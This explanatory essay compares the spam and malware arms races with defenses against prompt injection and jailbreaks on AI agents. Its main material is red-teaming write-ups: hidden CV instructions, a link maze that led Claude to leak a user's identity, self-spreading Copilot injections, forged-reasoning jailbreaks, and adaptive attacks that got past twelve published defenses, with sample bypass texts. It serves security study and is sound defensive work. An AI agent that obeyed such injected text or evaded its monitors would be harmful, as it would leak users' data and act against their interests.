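# What the spam and malware arms races predict for the adversarial robustness of AI agents

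## The attacks being compared and what a workable equilibrium means

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a computer system to keep doing its job when someone feeds it inputs meant to make it fail. Email filters and antivirus programs have needed it for decades, and AI agents now need it too. An AI agent is a language model that reads outside content and acts through tools such as email, a browser or a code runner. Anyone who can give an agent text to read can try to misuse it.

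Nobody has eliminated spam or malware, but mail providers, antivirus firms and operating-system vendors reduced most of the damage to a level that people and firms tolerate, and email stayed in use. That history suggests a forecast for AI agents: attacks will continue, but defenders will keep losses low enough for agents to become as ordinary as email. Whether the forecast holds depends on who attacks, who is harmed, what the attacker earns and who can reduce the harm.

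### Four attacks

Spam is unwanted bulk email. In *Spam and phishing in 2025*, the security company Kaspersky describes a campaign from autumn 2025 in which recipients could "win" an iPhone 17 Pro by answering a short survey, but then had to enter a card number to pay for delivery. The recipient loses the fee to the scammer, and sometimes everything else in the account. The mail provider is best placed to stop spam, because it sees the same campaign arrive in many mailboxes and can drop it before anyone reads it. In *The War Against Spam*, an account of Google's mail filtering from about 2007, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen counted as spam anything the user did not want, including phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted party to obtain passwords or money). They added that advertisements merely annoy people while phishing can do severe harm, so a filter might reasonably treat phishing more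 aggressively.

Malware is software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on. Kaspersky reports that in 2025 hospitals received emails that claimed to come from well-known insurers and threatened legal action over poor treatment. The attached "medical records" were a backdoor, a program that collects information about the machine and runs the attacker's commands. The attacker can use this access to steal data or extort money, which harms the hospital and may harm its patients. The possible defenders are the mail provider that scans the attachment, the antivirus program on the computer, the maker of the operating system and the hospital's own administrators.

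A jailbreak is an input that lets a user get a model to produce what its developer forbids. *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, a software developer's running log of the subject (Willison, 2026), describes one variety that Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied. The user asks for instructions for making an illegal drug and adds a passage, written in the style of the model's private reasoning, in which the rules appear to permit the request. Some models then comply. The attacker is the customer, who gains the forbidden answer, and the harm falls on third parties and on the developer's reputation. The developer can train the model to refuse, or screen requests with a classifier, a program that here sorts inputs into hostile and harmless. But one of the vulnerable models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it without the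 developer's servers or safeguards.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them against its user's interest. Many writers call this indirect prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate gets an interview, and the employer's selection is no longer fair. An attacker who targets an assistant that can also send email could gain whatever the assistant can reach. The model's developer, the firm that builds the agent and the user who grants it permissions can all defend against these attacks, but none of them controls what strangers write.

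Recipients of spam, hospitals and users of agents all want the defense to work and will report an attack if they notice it. Jailbreaking differs in an important way, because the attacker is the only person in the conversation and has no reason to report anything.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. An agent runs the model in a loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's email. The program around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of the tools and the user's request into one sequence. The model continues the sequence with a request to open the inbox. The program opens it and appends the text of the emails to the same sequence. The model may then output a summary or another tool request for the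 program to carry out.

If one of those emails contains a sentence phrased as an instruction, the model processes it together with the user's request, and nothing in the computation restricts authority to the user. David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

Developers use special markers to label which parts of the sequence came from the developer, the user or the model itself, and they train models to give those parts different weight. The labels make the right behavior more likely but don't guarantee it. Willison reports that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that a passage's style can influence a model more than its label does, which is why forged reasoning works as a jailbreak.

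Older software suffered from a similar confusion, but engineers found firmer fixes for it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. *AI Injection Attacks*, a post by a browser-security specialist who publishes as ericlaw, describes the same pattern in hardware. Ordinary computers keep code and data in the same memory. Attackers exploited this by overflowing data into places where the machine expected code, and processor makers later added a feature that separates the two more clearly. Language models have no equivalent separation so far. David C describes the current methods as attempts to overlay this distinction on a technology that lacks it, and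 doubts that they will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely.

Prompt injection defenders have no clean boundary to enforce, so they lack a tool that served malware defenders well. Spam filters never had such a boundary either, but they became useful anyway by estimating from content and context whether a message is hostile.

### Sorting a message and acting on it

A spam filter's output is a label: inbox, junk folder or rejection. When the filter lets a scam through, a person still has to open the message, believe it and type in a card number. Providers may even get a second chance. Microsoft's *From transparency to action* describes an automatic purge that pulls malicious messages out of inboxes after delivery. Microsoft credits its own purge with 70.8 percent of such removals and other vendors' products with the remaining 29.2 percent. (Those shares divide up the messages that somebody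 caught, and so give no count of the ones that everybody missed.)

An agent can turn the hostile text directly into an action. David C says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the CV-scoring system, that is one undeserved interview. An agent with private data and a web connection can do much more harm, as Ayush Paul showed in July 2026 with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, which could draw on memories of a user's past conversations and fetch web pages. Paul built a site that told visiting AI assistants to identify their user by following links one letter at a time. The sequence of page requests spelled out the user's name, home city and employer to the site's owner. Removing the page afterwards would not have undone the leak. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

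An injection can also spread, and in this respect it is more like malware than spam. Willison's log includes an attack by Håkon Måløy on Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft Word. Instructions hidden in a source document cause Copilot to copy them into the document it is helping to write, and the new document then carries the attack to the next person who uses it as a source.

### Counting errors

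A filter can fail in two ways, and each has its own rate. The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of hostile inputs that the filter wrongly lets through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly blocks. The testing organization Virus Bulletin measures both by sending live email through commercial filters. In the June edition, Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, used 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones over 16 days. Three of the filters did as follows, with counts to the nearest whole message:

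| Filter | Spam blocked | Spam let through | Miss rate | Legitimate mail delivered | Legitimate mail blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoSpamProxy | 97,747 | 12 | 0.01% | 1,177 | 0 | 0% |
| Rspamd Premium | 90,876 | 6,883 | 7.04% | 1,175 | 2 | 0.17% |
| Rspamd | 66,489 | 31,270 | 31.99% | 1,138 | 39 | 3.31% |

The zero in the first row may understate how often the filter blocks legitimate email. If the 1,177 legitimate emails were a random sample, a filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate message in 400 would still have about a 5 percent chance of blocking none of them.

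The share of alarms that are correct depends not only on these two rates but also on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are hostile. In the Virus Bulletin test the base rate was about 99 percent, far higher than in ordinary email, and Rspamd Premium blocked 90,876 spam messages and only two legitimate ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector with the same error rates screens a million web pages and emails for an agent, and that one in 10,000 contains an injection. The detector would catch 93 of the 100 hostile items but also block about 1,700 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 95 percent of its alarms would be false. Base rates vary a lot even within email, depending on what one counts. Microsoft (2026), in its annual *Digital Defense Report*, says that it screens 5.2 billion emails a day, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flagged 8.3B Phishing Emails in Q1 as QR Codes, CAPTCHAs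 Rise* gives the company's count of phishing emails for the first quarter of 2026. If the two figures cover the same mail, phishing made up a little under 2 percent of it.

A measured miss rate also applies only to the kinds of attacks tested. An adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or adjusts against the particular defense it faces, can succeed where thousands of stock attacks fail. Paul's site is an example. Anthropic had restricted Claude to addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, which stops an attacker from simply telling the model to visit an address with the stolen data in it. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, and Paul built the letter-by-letter maze around that exception. Spammers adapt too. Răileanu and Luca found a phishing message inside a genuine notification from Jira, a widely used office service, where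 it benefited from the reputation of the service that delivered it.

### What counts as a workable equilibrium

A workable equilibrium is a lasting state in which attacks continue but losses stay low enough for the system to remain in use. A rough formula separates the things that defenders can change:

total cost = (*N* × *m* × *c*) + (*H* × *f* × *d*)

Here *N* is the number of attacks, *m* the miss rate and *c* the average loss from an attack that gets through. *H* is the number of harmless inputs, *f* the false positive rate and *d* the loss from wrongly blocking one. The equilibrium holds as long as the total stays below what the system is worth to its users, even if none of the terms reaches zero.

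Email fits the definition. Kaspersky classified 44.99 percent of the world's email as spam in 2025, down 2.28 percentage points from 2024, with a peak of 52.87 percent in November. Around 2007, some estimates were as high as 90 percent, according to an article by Gautham Koorma that 150sec republished. Attackers are still active. The industry group APWG recorded 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025 and 3.76 million in 2024, according to its *Phishing Activity Trends Report 4th Quarter 2025*.

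Most spam never reaches anyone. Google says in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. It repeats the percentage for phishing and malware in *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025). At that volume, a miss rate of 0.1 percent would still let through about 14 million messages a day, but Gmail has more than a billion users, so any one of them would rarely get one. Google doesn't explain how it measured the percentage, and a provider can hardly count the misses that nobody notices. Virus Bulletin's tests make the figure believable, however. Nine of the ten full commercial products in the June test caught over 99.3 percent of spam without blocking a single legitimate email, and one product reached 99.994 percent in Răileanu and Luca's September edition of the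 *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026). These results probably make the industry look somewhat better than it is, since about half of the products were tested privately and their scores are unpublished.

Defenders also block a great deal of malware, but the losses from what they miss are much less even than with spam. Microsoft blocks 4.7 million new malicious files a day, and Kaspersky blocked 144.7 million malicious email attachments in 2025, 19 million more than the year before. A missed advertisement wastes a few seconds, while a missed backdoor can lead to ransomware, which locks an organization's files until it pays. Extortion and ransomware drove more than half of the attacks with a known motive in Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). In the formula, *m* is small for both spam and malware, but for malware a few very large losses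 dominate *c*. People still use computers, so an equilibrium of a kind exists, although one malicious attachment can still do serious harm to an organization such as a hospital.

Six mechanisms produced these results, and they act on different terms. Retraining the filter on fresh examples keeps *m* and *f* low as attackers change their methods. Economic deterrence reduces *N*, because attackers give up campaigns that no longer pay. Reputation also lowers *m*, by using the past behavior of a sender, file or website as evidence about what it will do next. Layering means that an attack has to get past every one of several defenses. Containment reduces *c* by limiting what a program can do once an attacker controls it. Tolerated failure changes none of the terms, but users and firms accept the remaining losses because the system is still worth having.

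## How spam and malware filters keep up with evasion

A spam filter gets worse if nobody updates it, because spammers keep changing their messages until some get through. Mail providers and antivirus firms therefore repeatedly collect new samples, label them as hostile or harmless, retrain the filter, deploy it and watch for attacks it misses, which become the next samples. Early research mostly ignored this cycle. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, objected that researchers generally treated spam as a static text classification problem, although real mail arrives as a stream and the filter's two kinds of error, blocking legitimate mail and letting spam through, are not equally harmful.

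### The loop, step by step

A large mail provider has plenty of samples because all its users' mail passes through its servers. Many defenders also run spam traps, addresses that no real person uses, so almost anything sent to them is spam. Antivirus firms and testers need other sources. The testing laboratory AVLab (2026), for example, gathers live malware from public threat feeds, open and closed sharing groups, and honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attacks.

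Labeling is harder because Gmail relies heavily on users clicking "Report Spam" or "Not Spam", and those clicks can mislead, according to Taylor and colleagues. Users click only to correct mistakes, and many never click. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies of it look like mail that people accepted, and careless training would teach the filter that the campaign is legitimate. Wrongly blocked mail gets even fewer corrections, because hardly anyone looks in the spam folder. Google's engineers therefore use rules of thumb to choose training messages, and they use semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labeled messages with many unlabeled ones.

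During retraining, an algorithm calculates how much weight to give each feature of a message, such as a word, a header detail or text extracted from an image. Before filters worked this way, people wrote the rules by hand. The open-source filter SpamAssassin checked each email against hundreds of these rules, and according to 150sec, spammers got around such rules within days.

Once the new filter is running, the defenders look for what it misses. Google's engineers want to be able to explain any single verdict, partly so they can debug the system. They have seen spammers move over months to reputable free email services to get around sender authentication, which checks that a message comes from the domain it names. They have also seen a phishing campaign against one bank's customers in which the source and content of the messages could change hourly, so the filter had to learn from a small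 number of examples.

Language models now do some of the monitoring for new evasion techniques. The network company Cloudflare uses them to tag emails by type. It found from the tags that many malicious messages imitated ordinary sales outreach, and then collected more messages of that kind from across its network. Cloudflare says it can often spot a new technique this way before customers report many missed emails.

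### A spam score with numbers

The simplest statistical filter is naive Bayes. It estimates the odds that a message is spam from the words in it, and it is "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence:

log odds of spam = log [*P*(spam) / *P*(legitimate)] + sum over words of log [*P*(word | spam) / *P*(word | legitimate)]

*P*(word | spam) is the share of spam that contains the word. Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero. Suppose also that a prize scam contains "winner", "card" and "delivery". The frequencies below are invented, and the calculation leaves out words that aren't in the message.

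| Word | Share of spam with it | Share of legitimate mail with it | Ratio | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winner | 8% | 0.2% | 40 | +3.69 |
| card | 6% | 2% | 3 | +1.10 |
| delivery | 10% | 5% | 2 | +0.69 |
| attached | 2% | 10% | 1/5 | −1.61 |
| meeting | 2% | 8% | 1/4 | −1.39 |

The first three words add up to 5.48, which means odds of 240 to 1 that the message is spam. Whether the filter should block it depends on how bad each kind of error is. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) assigned a value of 1 to a correct verdict, −1 to a missed spam and, in one of its settings, −100 to a blocked legitimate message. With those values, the filter should block a message only when the odds exceed (1 + 100) / (1 + 1) = 50.5, or 3.92 on the log scale. The scam's odds are far above that, so the filter blocks it.

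Now the spammer adds "attached" and "meeting" at the bottom. The score drops to 2.48, or odds of 12 to 1 that the message is spam. That is still a 92 percent chance, but the message goes to the inbox because the defender set the blocking threshold at 98 percent to avoid losing real mail.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer must add to a message to get it past a filter. They trained filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled before May 2004, then attacked them with words from a dictionary and from public collections of text. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained random words. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better.

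A spammer who can send test messages does better still. The spammer starts with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks, and changes one word at a time until the verdict flips, which yields a message that only just counts as spam. The spammer then adds dictionary words to that message one by one, and any word that gets it accepted is a good word. A longer version of the search ranks the words by strength. The table gives the number of added words that got half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets. The maximum entropy filter in the last column also adds up word weights, but its training fits them directly to telling spam from legitimate mail.

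| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No test messages | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Without an attacker, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent less spam than the other filter. But it put very large weights on some words, and an attacker could defeat it with nine of the most effective ones. So accuracy on ordinary mail is a poor guide to robustness.

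Retraining repaired both filters. In the example above, if spammers overuse the two innocent words until "attached" appears in 10 percent of spam and "meeting" in 8 percent, both ratios become 1, both logs become zero, and the scam's odds return to 240 to 1. In Lowd and Meek's experiment, good words had cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63 and almost 100 percent. After retraining on 5,000 messages that included the padded spam, the filters blocked as much spam as before the attack, to within about one percent. The test was preliminary, however, and the simulated spammer kept using the old word list. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers find new words.

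### Filtering as a game with costs

Dalvi and colleagues modeled the defender and the spammer together. The defender gains from correct verdicts and loses from wrong ones. The spammer gains when a spam gets through but loses a little with every change to it, since a message with too many changes no longer sells anything. The spammer's best strategy is to find the changes that bring the score under the threshold with the smallest loss, and to make them only if that loss is less than the gain. In the experiments, a delivered spam was worth 20 and each added word subtracted 1, so the spammer would add at most 20 words.

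A defender who knows this can plan for it. When a message looks legitimate, the improved filter checks which spam messages a spammer could most easily have turned into it, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. The researchers tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages before the spammer changed anything. Once the spammer added words, it missed all 481, while the improved filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. Spam was harder to catch when the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead of adding new ones. Naive Bayes then missed 408 messages and the improved filter missed 164.

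These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the whole filter. Lowd and Meek's later paper, *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge unrealistic, but showed that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about a filter that adds up weights to attack it, just by querying it.

In game theory, an equilibrium is a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. When Dalvi and colleagues ran their game between spammers and a filter for many rounds, the players never reached one. Spammers added words that the filter associated with legitimate mail. When retraining weakened that association, they dropped the words, and the association returned. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels, though it beat ordinary naive Bayes in every round. Defenders can therefore live with an endless cycle instead of an equilibrium,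 as long as they can tolerate the losses in its worse phase.

### Signatures, self-changing code and Cohen's proof

Early antivirus programs searched files for signatures, short sequences of code that appear in a known piece of malware and almost nowhere else. An analyst would get a sample, extract a signature and send it to every customer. Attackers can easily evade this kind of detection. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes a virus that marks infected files with the line 1234567 and a scanner that looks for this line. An attacker who knows about the scanner can evade it by changing the line to 123456.

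Attackers later automated the changes to their malware. Polymorphic malware encrypts most of its own code with a new key each time it copies itself, and other kinds rewrite their instructions without changing what the program does. Cohen sketched an early version that inserts random, useless statements between the working ones. This automation partly explains why Microsoft can block 4.7 million new malicious files in a day, since many of them are probably altered copies of old programs.

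Cohen also proved that no detector can be perfect. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect others "by modifying them to include a possibly evolved copy of itself". Suppose a detector were right about every program. An attacker could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of the verdict. If the detector labels it a virus, it infects nothing, and if the detector clears it, it starts infecting files. The detector is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is right about every program.

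The proof also applies to detectors that watch what a program does instead of how it looks. Cohen's example is a compiler, a program that turns source code into software. A compiler meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, but it does this only for certain inputs, and recognizing those inputs in advance is the same impossible problem. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar proofs for other tasks, such as detecting malware that waits for a trigger.

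The proof shows that every detector gets some program wrong, but it does not limit how much real malware an imperfect detector can catch. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that defenders should aim for methods that work well in practice. Cohen had already suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses to catch many viruses, and expected a shifting "balance of coexistent viruses and defenses".

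He also explained that behavior is useful evidence because some actions are rare in normal use, so a program that performs many of them is suspicious. A modern example is a program that rapidly encrypts a user's documents. An attacker who knows the alarm threshold can stay below it, but then the malware has to work slowly and may do less damage. This gives behavioral detection an advantage over signatures, which attackers can evade with almost no effort by changing the code. AVLab now scores products on measures that include whether they block a threat as it arrives from the web, whether they stop it once it runs, and how long they take to neutralize it.

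### The Cylance bypass

Machine learning was meant to recognize new malware without a signature. Cylance, an antivirus company, trained a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. In July 2019, researchers at the firm Skylight Cyber announced that they could get most malware past it by adding text to the end of a file, without changing the malicious code.

The weakness came from an attempt to avoid false positives. According to SC Media, Cylance had put certain files from a video game on a list of trusted programs, perhaps because the product kept flagging them. Skylight's researchers found that the product strongly favored the game and copied strings from the game's main program into malware, which was in effect a good-word attack on an antivirus program. In a summary reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Skylight reported that the attack worked for all of the ten most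 common malware programs of May 2019 and for close to 90 percent of a sample of 384. Cylance disputed the label "universal bypass" and put the success rate at 50 percent in its own tests. At either rate, an unskilled attacker would have needed only a few tries.

Cylance quickly patched one attack but left the general weakness in place. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) dates the disclosure to July 18 and the automatic patch to July 21. The company removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering and changed the model to detect when a few features dominate the score. The center, which coordinates the repair of software flaws, expected this to stop the published strings from working and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough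 to work with, and it advised customers to add other kinds of detection.

### What the loop depends on

A rough calculation shows when retraining works. Suppose that a filter needs *k* reports before it can recognize a new campaign, that a share *q* of recipients report it, and that the campaign consists of *S* messages. Then

share delivered before the filter adapts ≈ *k* / (*q* × *S*)

If the filter needs 100 reports and one recipient in 200 sends one, about 20,000 messages arrive before it adapts. In a campaign of ten million messages that is 0.2 percent. A campaign of 5,000 messages would produce only 25 reports, so the filter would never adapt and all of the messages would arrive. (The formula leaves out the time needed to retrain, which makes things worse for the defender.)

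The loop therefore needs plenty of labels and attackers who send in bulk. Spam traps supply labels without waiting for complaints, but they only receive mail from spammers who write to addresses indiscriminately. An attacker who writes one careful email to one accountant will probably miss every trap, and only the victim can report it.

Sharing samples helps filters adapt to small campaigns sooner, because reports from every provider count toward the same total. If ten providers each receive a tenth of the ten million messages and keep their reports to themselves, each delivers 20,000 messages before its filter adapts, for a total of 200,000. If they pool their reports immediately, the total stays at 20,000. The malware feeds and sharing groups that AVLab draws on serve the same purpose.

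The calculation also assumes that the attack stays the same long enough for the reports to matter. An attacker who finds a new disguise after every 20,000 messages will always be ahead of this filter. Finding one takes experiments, so defenders try to prevent the attacker from studying the filter. Taylor and colleagues explain that Google decided against sorting each user's spam folder by score. Sorting would have encouraged people to look for wrongly blocked mail, but spammers regularly send test messages and would have learned from the order. Spammers also put invisible images in their emails to learn which messages had reached someone, since they could detect when an email program loaded the image. 150sec reports that email programs responded by no longer loading images automatically.

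Keeping a filter secret makes it harder for attackers to experiment on but doesn't stop them. Lowd and Meek calculate that 100,000 test messages are reasonable for getting ten million emails delivered, while even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Adding random errors to the filter's verdicts would not help much, because the attacker can repeat each test and average the results. Secrecy is harder for antivirus firms than for mail providers, because antivirus products run on customers' computers, where a researcher or an attacker can reverse-engineer them, as Skylight did.

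Attackers can also corrupt the data a filter learns from. Nelson and other researchers at Berkeley attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter that retrained on its users' mail, by sending spam full of ordinary words. The filter caught the messages, learned to treat those words as signs of spam, and began to block legitimate mail. Controlling 1 percent of the training messages was enough to make the filter unusable. A targeted version of the attack kept a chosen legitimate email out of the victim's inbox 90 percent of the time. One defense checks whether each new training message would make the filter worse on a separate set of mail, but according to 150sec it took too much computation to run at scale. Providers with millions of users have some protection because an attacker would have to send a very large number of messages to make up 1 percent of their training data.

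### Spam and malware written with language models

Language models could weaken two of these conditions. They can reword every copy of a message, so a campaign of a million emails contains few exact repeats, and they can experiment on the filter in the spammer's place. Producing variants is easy. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, used language models to turn a collection of real emails into 23,100 different versions for a test set.

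Spammers now use language models widely. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), by the email security company Barracuda and researchers from Columbia and Chicago, examined unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. The researchers calibrated their detectors on emails from before the release of ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written. By April 2025, language models wrote about 51 percent of the spam and about 14 percent of the emails that impersonate a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, reports that attackers mainly used the models to correct their English and to test different wordings against filters. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, was not worried as long as such spam remains text. But the study covered only emails that Barracuda had detected, so it shows that filters catch a lot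 of AI-written spam but does not estimate how much they miss.

Criminals can now buy software that runs these experiments. The security company Varonis describes a kit called SpamGPT that sends test emails to accounts the attacker controls and checks whether they land in the inbox. A newer kit, TheMailer, also rewrites a blocked message until it gets through and removes signs of machine writing. Udinmwen (2026), in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, reports that it costs $6,000. Its rewriting is in effect Lowd and Meek's search for good words, done with a language model instead of a dictionary.

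Laboratory tests suggest that such rewriting can work well when the filter is a language model. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, had one model explain why a message looked like spam, a second turn the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrite the message, for up to eight rounds. This method and a simpler version of it got between 25 and 75 percent of the spam past GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. An older method that relied on typos, synonyms and blind paraphrasing got at most 1 percent through. Some of the messages that got past Llama were only fragments of the originals and might not have worked as spam. Both models were far behind the best ones of 2026, and they judged only the text, without information about the sender or the links.

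Adding good words to spam also still works. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025), filters built on the early language models BERT and GPT-2 missed about 1 percent of the spam in one collection of emails. When the researchers put certain "magic words" at the start of the messages, the filters missed all of the spam, though the effect weakened when the words came later. Antipov reported in *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых* (July 2026) that text salting, which pads an email with irrelevant text, had fooled an AI-based mail filter. The Russian headline describes it as the same trick as in the 2000s.

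Commercial filters check more than a message's wording. Microsoft (2025) describes a phishing campaign from August 2025 that came from a small business's hijacked email account and probably used AI to disguise its code. Microsoft blocked it using evidence about the messages' infrastructure, behavior and context, most of which stays the same whether a person or an AI writes the text. The disguise also left traces that helped detection. The security company Proofpoint is less confident about behavioral evidence. According to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026), Proofpoint finds that AI-written phishing evades many familiar signals, and it recommends its own method of judging a message's intent. Both companies are describing their own products. Defenders can use language models too. In *Evaluating Large Language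 Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), fully automated phishing emails had a 54 percent click-through rate, the same as emails written by human experts, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97.25 percent of 381 emails correctly with no false alarms.

Good filters have kept up with evasion, and the best evidence for this comes from independent tests. In Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* (2016), years before language models could write usable spam, one product caught 99.95 percent of spam. In June 2026, Virus Bulletin (2026) found that Bitdefender's filter caught 99.982 percent of spam, 99.940 percent of phishing and all of the malware, with no false positives. If AI-written spam were defeating the leading products, some sign of it should have appeared by now.

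Some filters catch less spam than the leading commercial ones. One commercial product caught 92.759 percent in Răileanu and Luca's March 2026 test. The open-source filter Rspamd caught 91.003 percent in their June 2025 test, but only about 68 percent a year later. The mix of spam changes from test to test, so the drop may have little to do with AI. But the leading commercial filters caught nearly all the spam in the June 2026 test, plausibly because their makers see far more fresh samples.

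However, much of the spam in these tests comes from feeds such as Project Honey Pot, which use spam traps and therefore collect bulk mail. The tests provide little evidence about how filters handle messages written for one person, where the loop is weakest and a language model saves the attacker the most work.

The evidence is thinner for malware. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey, cites work from 2023 in which researchers used ChatGPT to produce polymorphic malware. Antivirus firms had already been dealing with self-changing code for decades, so easier production of variants alone should trouble them less than a model that invents new behavior. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) tested 20 products by checking whether each threat managed to alter the computer, and marked down products with many false alarms. Seven of the 20 earned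 the highest award, according to AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Threats Demand Real Results* (2026). The test used whatever malware was in circulation, so it did not separately measure how products fare against AI-written malware.

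## How injection and jailbreak defenses fare against adaptive attackers

Most published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection looked strong when their inventors tested them, usually on collections of known attacks. A spam filter tested only on last year's spam would look strong too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of these defenses with methods adapted to each one. Most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their inventors' tests, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

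### Twelve defenses and how they failed

The researchers tested 12 defenses, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Three only add text to the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to tell the model which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. RPO, a jailbreak defense, adds a passage that an optimization program has tuned to prevent harmful answers. Another three retrain the model on examples of attacks. StruQ and Meta SecAlign do this to resist injections, and Circuit Breakers does it to resist jailbreaks. Four use a separate detector to check the model's input or output (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor).

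The remaining two defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the outside text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it probably followed instructions in the text instead, so Data Sentinel flags the text. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request for a summary in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the outside text probably caused the call.

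In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed a text, sent it to the defended system, scored the result and revised the most promising attempts. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer looked for good words in much the same way. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts and another model rated each result from 1 to 10, for up to 800 attempts. In the reinforcement learning attack, the researchers also retrained the attacking model on its own results so that it improved against the particular defense. They tried a gradient attack, which uses the target model's internal calculations to choose words, only on RPO, and they consider such attacks still unreliable. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

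The table shows how the search attack performed on AgentDojo, a public test set of simulated office and travel tasks. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last, where it ran on Meta SecAlign, a defense that is itself a model. The success rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent carried out the hidden task. The stock attack used one fixed template, while the search attack allowed repeated attempts.

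| Defense | Stock attack | Search attack | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
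| Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

Adding text to the prompt did little to stop the attacker. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it the agent completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks, apparently because the detector blocked much harmless content.

Detectors miss some injections because a good injection need not look like an attack. One text that got past Protect AI's detector stated that company policy required anyone rescheduling a meeting to delete a certain temporary file. Office workers often get notes like that, so a detector strict enough to block this one would block many real ones. The search beat MELON with an instruction that told the agent to send an email if it was working on the user's real task and to behave normally if it was only summarizing. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded in 76 percent of scenarios without any information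 about MELON, and in 95 percent when the researchers let it use MELON's published design.

Reinforcement learning attacks got past the injection defenses StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case the researchers tried. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the same kind of attack got past two jailbreak defenses, RPO 98 percent of the time and Circuit Breakers every time. One successful jailbreak presented a request for dangerous instructions as research for a spy thriller.

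The choice of model mattered more than most of the defenses. When GPT-5 Mini ran the agent, the stock attack never worked, with or without a defense, but the search attack succeeded in 47 to 81 percent of scenarios. The researchers expect that a larger budget would raise those rates.

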